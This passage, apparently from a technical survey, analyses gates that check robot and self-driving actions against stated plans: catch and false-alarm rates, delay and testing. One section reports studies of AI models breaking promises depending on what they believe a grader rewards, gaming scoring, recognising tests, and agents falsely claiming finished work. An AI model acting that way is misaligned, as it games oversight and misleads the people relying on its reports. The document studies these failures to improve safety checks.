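| Verifier | Evidence about the path | Mismatches caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Positions and speeds | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | The same, plus position in the lane from a map | 23 | 16 |
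| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same, plus position in the lane from a map | 21 | 4 |

With the map, a model small enough to run on one graphics card caught more mismatches than a frontier model without the map. In one scene, the plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Within its lane, the car did move left as planned, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

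The map contains no information about other vehicles, so it can't show whether a car is keeping its distance. It also doesn't help the gate detect a false plan. Yu and colleagues initially collected 150 plans and judged 50 of them unreliable. Of those 50, 43 contained a claim that the scene didn't support. An independent verifier should therefore check the plan's claims about the scene as well as the path, ideally using a sensor that the controller doesn't rely on.

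### Harm from steps that each match

Sometimes the plan is sound, the path matches it, and the result is still dangerous. For the 100 sound plans, Yu and colleagues found nine unsafe paths, two of which matched their plans. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths picked from hazardous scenes, five matched. A perfect consistency check would have passed all seven.

Those were single plans covering 6.4 seconds. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a longer series of matching steps adds up to harm, but it could happen. For example, a robot might wipe a table every hour and put a glass back "where it was", with an allowed error of 3 cm. If it measures from the glass's last position and always errs 2 cm towards the edge, then after ten rounds the glass has moved 20 cm and may be about to fall, even though every step passed the check.

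Steps that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. A robot might put a tea towel on the hob, then a pan beside it, and then turn on the heat. A gate that checks only the current step, "turn on the heat", has no record of the towel.

The remedy is to check outcomes over the whole task, using conditions that don't reset at each step. For example, the glass must stay at least 10 cm from the edge, and nothing flammable may be on a hot hob. The task contracts described earlier can include such conditions, but they cover only the harms someone thought to list. A check on the real outcome may also come too late to prevent an injury. Simulating the whole task first gives earlier warning, but prediction errors build up over a long sequence.

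### Accidental emptiness and deliberate gaming

All the failures described so far can happen by accident. The arm that never fitted the nut had only repeated whatever earned a reward, and nothing suggests that it represented the verifier. Deliberate gaming would require a model to form beliefs about the check and choose its plan or action to satisfy it.

Language models can do something close to this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

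Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The promise resembles a stated plan, and a gate that compared it with the model's next command could have blocked the tool. The later version's honesty depended to a worrying degree on what it believed the grader rewarded. A robot model with the same tendency might keep its plans and actions consistent only where it expected a check.

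Accidental exploitation may also lead to deliberate exploitation. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. When the choice of coding style was neutral, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. All of this evidence comes from coding tasks and planted beliefs, so it can't show how common such behaviour would be in robots.

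Software agents also deceive people outside experiments. *Scheming in the wild (2026)*, a collection of incidents from public sources, includes many agents that deceived their users, most often by pretending to do work. One coding agent falsely claimed to have saved files to disk.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from agents that move through a physical-looking world. It tested vision-language models in a Minecraft version of Among Us, where two of eight players must secretly eliminate the others. Those two pretended to do ordinary tasks and stalked their victims before attacking. But the rules required them to deceive, and they had a full map of the game. In ten games where they had only a first-person view, as a robot would, they didn't eliminate anyone.

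No published study seems to show a robot or driving model deliberately gaming a check on its plan. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few researchers have looked and robots with such checks are rare. A developer could adapt the o3 experiment by training two copies of a robot's model on opposite beliefs about what the gate checks, such as only the choice of object or only the speed of the hand. If each copy became careless about whatever it believed was unchecked, the developer would have direct evidence of gaming. Finding no such carelessness would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't game checks, since Højmark and colleagues also saw models recognise such a setup as a test and choose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

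## Weighing false alarms, delay and lost work

A gate prevents some wrong actions, but it also blocks some right ones and slows the robot down. A designer can estimate whether the gate is worthwhile from a few error rates, the length of the delay and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### How many alarms are correct

TRUST, which corrects driving plans as the model writes them, includes a monitor that flags plans likely to be wrong. Karnik and colleagues found that the monitor caught 86.4% of wrong plans and also flagged 10.3% of right ones. It checks whether the plan is right, not whether the action fits the plan, but catches and false alarms can be weighed the same way for a consistency check.

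In their test, 24.1% of the plans were wrong. Out of every 1,000 plans, the monitor would therefore flag 208 of the 241 wrong ones and 78 of the 759 right ones, so 73% of its flags would be correct. In general, if $q$ is the share of plans that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $r$ the share of right plans that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{qc}{qc + r(1-q)}$$

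The table keeps TRUST's error rates and changes only how often the plan is wrong.

| Plans that are wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 plans | False alarms per 1,000 plans | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1% | 208 | 78 | 73% |
| 5% | 43 | 98 | 31% |
| 1% | 9 | 102 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 103 | 1% |

Ordinary driving is probably closer to the lower rows, because the researchers chose scenes in which the model's plans contradicted one another. The monitor may also raise fewer false alarms in easier scenes, so the last column could be too pessimistic. But the monitor caught only 71.2% of wrong plans when a different language model judged which plans were wrong.

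### From error rates to stops per hour

A robot that writes a plan every two seconds writes 1,800 an hour. If nearly all are right and the gate stops the robot at every flag, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 18 needless stops an hour. TRUST's rate of 10.3% would mean about 185.

To limit needless stops to one every 100 hours, the gate could wrongly flag only one plan in 180,000. The more accurate learned verifiers described earlier wrongly reject around 5% of good actions, which is roughly 9,000 times too many. A robot arm can avoid most of these stops by generating another action after a flag, but a car has less time to do that.

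Requiring two flags in a row before stopping the robot is likely to prevent fewer needless stops than it would if false alarms were independent. Checks two seconds apart usually involve almost the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will often cause another. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would fall to 0.01%, or one needless stop every 5.6 hours. If a second false alarm instead followed half of the first ones, the 18 false alarms an hour would produce nine needless stops, 50 times as many.

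Waiting for a second flag also delays the response to real errors. A car at 10 m/s travels 20 m between the two checks. If the gate independently catches 86.4% of errors at each check, it will catch only 75% of them twice in a row. Running two checks at once on different evidence, such as a camera and a map, should work better.

A designer can measure all this on recorded runs by counting how often one false alarm follows another.

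### What the delay costs

SEAL simulates candidate actions and runs one whose outcome fits the plan. Wu and colleagues found that it took an average of 147 milliseconds per step with one candidate and 347 milliseconds with ten. A car at 10 m/s would travel about 3.5 m in 347 milliseconds. Going from one candidate to ten raised the time for generating actions from 86 to 184 milliseconds and the time for verifying them from 61 to 163. The robot also finished its tasks in fewer steps, which recovers some of the lost time.

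The average delay per step is much shorter than the longest wait. Each query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds in the background, and an eight-second wait spread over 50 steps would add only 160 milliseconds to each. In a simulation, the can of soup doesn't move during that wait, but a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 70 to 100 m before the answer arrived. A designer should therefore measure the longest wait before a movement as well as the average.

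Alpamayo 1.5 with TRUST took 2.27 seconds per step on a data-centre GPU, long enough to travel about 23 m at the same speed. TRUST added 81% to the model's own time, which is about one second, or 10 m of travel. Most of the added time comes from scoring alternative words to correct the plan. A gate that only flagged bad plans would be faster, but a separate model with 4 billion parameters would still have to read every plan.

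Delay also matters for slow robots. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on objects moving at 0.1 m/s. A 100-millisecond delay, during which the object moves only 1 cm, cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

They give two reasons. The images behind each movement are older, which matters for precise work, and a robot that pauses while its model computes loses the continuous motion that some tasks require. Let $H$ be the number of commands the robot carries out from each chunk, and $L$ the delay, counted in commands. For a robot that pauses, the images behind a command are on average this many commands old:

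$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

If a robot executes commands in chunks of five, at 50 milliseconds per command, and waits 100 milliseconds before each chunk, it stands still for two-sevenths of the time and the images it acts on are 200 milliseconds old on average. If a gate adds another 150 milliseconds to each wait, the robot stands still half the time and the images are 350 milliseconds old on average.

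A robot can avoid the pauses by computing its next chunk while it carries out the current one. If it also starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends, the average age becomes $(3L-1)/2$ commands. With the original delay, the average is 125 milliseconds instead of 200. With the gate, it is 350 milliseconds, so the robot keeps moving but its images are no fresher than if it had paused.

Checking chunks more often also gives the gate more chances to be wrong. Without the gate's added delay, the robot would produce ten chunks a second instead of about three. A verifier that had the same error rate but was fast enough to check them all would raise more than three times as many false alarms.

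### Making the model faster

A faster model leaves more time for a check. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, sped up Alpamayo 1.5 mainly by removing repeated work:

- The model processes only the newest camera images and reuses its stored results for the older ones.
- A small draft model proposes several words of the plan at once, and the main model accepts or rejects them. This cut the time for writing the plan from 272 to 58 milliseconds.
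- The action expert skips four of the eight steps in which it refines the path.
- The language model uses less precise numbers, which take less time to process.

The table shows the time for one path. It also includes NVIDIA's newer, much smaller model, whose figure comes from NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

| Model | Computer | Time | Distance at 10 m/s |
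|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Workstation GPU | 717 ms | 7.2 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Workstation GPU | 151 ms | 1.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor, built for robots | 3,770 ms | 38 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor, built for robots | 944 ms | 9.4 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | DRIVE AGX Thor, built for cars | 160–190 ms | 1.6–1.9 m |

Across 100 simulated drives, collisions fell from 19% to 15% with FlashDrive, while driving in the wrong lane rose from 45% to 51%. Either change could be due to chance. But reusing old results affected the path much more than the text, adding about 0.3 m to the path error until Li and colleagues retrained the action expert. They did not measure whether the path still matched the text, so a designer should repeat the intervention test on the faster version.

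Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing its reasoning only when needed, so in some cycles a gate may have no new plan to check. The gate can hold the car to the last plan until it expires, or it can require a new one and give up some of the time saved.

A gate that chooses among several paths requires more computation. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate plan for each path, and generating six paths took 13.3 seconds on a desktop computer. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, cut this to 4.1 seconds, mostly by having all six paths share one plan. The paths remained about as varied and accurate as before. Sharing a plan also suits a gate, which can then compare all six paths with the same plan.

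### Reusing old reasoning

Writing a plan slows some robot arms even more. Lu and colleagues cite models that, on the same GPU, acted 0.3 to 0.5 times a second when they wrote out their reasoning and 3 to 4 times a second when they didn't.

Much of that reasoning repeats what the model wrote a moment earlier. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that on average only 8.4% of the high-level plan changed from one step to the next. Their method therefore uses the previous step's reasoning as context to generate all the parts of the new reasoning at the same time. In an asynchronous version, the robot acts as soon as its movement is ready, while the text keeps updating in the background.

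| Version | Time per step, simulation | Success | Time per step, real arm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,997 ms | 70.3% | 5,556 ms | 64.0% |
| Reused reasoning | 2,156 ms | 80.0% | 2,479 ms | 63.3% |
| Reused and asynchronous | 686 ms | 77.5% | 716 ms | 70.0% |

The asynchronous version is fast and performs well, but its actions depend less on its reasoning. Duan and colleagues measured this by making the model act after only part of its reasoning and comparing that action with its final one. A large difference means the remaining text mattered. The difference was generally smaller for the asynchronous version, probably because its text and actions came from different moments. The version that only reused its reasoning showed a difference close to the original's at most stages.

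The text on the screen may be newer than the text the controller used, so a gate that compares the latest text with the latest action could flag a mismatch that isn't there or miss a real one. The software should number each version of the plan and label every action with the version the controller used. The gate can then compare the action with that version and separately check whether the version is still current.

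Limiting the age of the reasoning and training the controller to act on old reasoning also help. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a driving system whose slow part updates its summary of the scene every 0.2 seconds while the fast part acts every 0.05 seconds. The summary is never more than three fast steps behind, and the fast part is trained with outdated summaries.

### Testing a gate before giving it control

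A designer should first run the gate without letting it affect the robot. The gate makes every check and logs what it would have done. The log should include how long each check took and which version of the plan it used.

People then label the cases where the gate and the controller disagreed, without seeing the gate's score. They also need to label a random sample of the actions that passed, to estimate how many errors the gate missed. Suppose the gate flags 1,200 of 100,000 actions, and 240 of those flags are correct. In a random sample of 2,000 actions that passed, people find four errors. That suggests the gate missed about 198 errors among the 98,800 actions that passed, and caught about 55% of all errors. With only four errors in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 82%, so the designer should label more.

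Next, the designer sets the threshold according to what each mistake costs. Let $M$ be the cost of letting a wrong action through and $F$ the cost of blocking a right one. The gate should block an action when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the gate should block any action with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. This works only if the verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so the designer should check that about 2% of the labelled actions scored at 2% are wrong.

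Karnik and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the highest average of the share of wrong plans caught and the share of right plans passed. This implicitly weights a missed error about three times as heavily as a false alarm when 24.1% of plans are wrong, and 99 times as heavily when 1% are wrong. Either ratio might be reasonable, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

The same harms determine whether the gate is worth having at all. If 1% of plans were wrong, TRUST's monitor would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct flag. Using it as a gate would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than 12 times as much harm as a needless stop, even before counting the delay. The harm from a stop includes any danger it creates.

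Real errors may be too rare to test the gate thoroughly, so the designer should also create some. One way is to keep a recorded action and change its plan, for example to "pick up the cream cheese" when the arm picked up the soup. The gate should flag this mismatch. The designer should change one kind of statement at a time, as Karnik and colleagues did with DeepThinkVLA, to see which kinds of mismatch the gate misses. The test should also include paraphrases of the original plan, which the gate should let through. Invented mismatches are often more obvious than real ones, so the gate will probably do worse in use than in the test.

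A test with no failures still leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a rate of $p$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ hours without a failure, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 hours, that limit is one failure per 1,000 hours. The rule also applies to the planted mismatches. If the gate catches all 300, its miss rate on similar mismatches is probably below 1%.

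A fleet of 100 robots can log 3,000 operating hours in 30 hours, but those hours may not include a wet floor, a night shift or the busiest week of the year. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours. A new version of the model or the verifier restarts the count. To support a rate below one in a million hours, 100 vehicles would have to run day and night for more than three years without a failure.

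Testing the gate without letting it block the robot also can't show what the robot does after a block, or whether people start to ignore the alarms. The last test should therefore let the gate block the robot in a closed area, with someone ready to take over.

### A warehouse robot and a road vehicle

The following calculation uses illustrative inputs to compare the same gate on two machines. It assumes that the gate always allows protective reactions, such as braking for a person, and that a separate safety check acts without waiting for the gate.

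| Illustrative input | Warehouse robot | Road vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Checks per hour | 360 | 1,800 |
| Actions that wrongly depart from the plan | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong departures the gate catches | 85% | 85% |
| Right actions the gate blocks | 1% | 1% |
| Delay per check | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Cost of a missed departure | 2 minutes to replace a wrong item | 1 crash per 100,000 |
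| Cost of a stop | 15 seconds | 1 crash per 200,000 |

These inputs give the following results:

| Result | Warehouse robot | Road vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled during the delay | 18 cm | 5.3 m |
| Wrong departures caught per hour | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Needless stops per hour | 3.6 | 18 |
| Stops that are justified | 46% | 8% |

In the warehouse, catching 3.1 wrong items saves 367 seconds of work an hour. Stops, justified or not, take up 99 of those seconds, and the delay from checking takes up another 126, so the gate saves about 142 seconds an hour overall. If each check took longer than about 0.74 seconds, the gate would lose more time than it saved. A verifier that took eight seconds per check would add 48 minutes to every hour's work, unless the robot could run the checks while carrying out actions that had already passed.

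On the road, wrong departures would cause 18 crashes per million hours without the gate. The gate reduces these to 2.7, but it also makes the car stop about every three minutes, and those stops cause about 98 crashes, so the total rises to about 100.

To break even, the gate would have to wrongly block less than about 0.085% of correct actions, a twelfth of the assumed rate. Changing the fallback might be easier. If the car slowed gently instead of stopping, and this caused only one crash per two million flags, the total would fall to about 12.5 crashes per million hours. The gate would then be worth having if its delay added fewer than 5.5 crashes per million hours.
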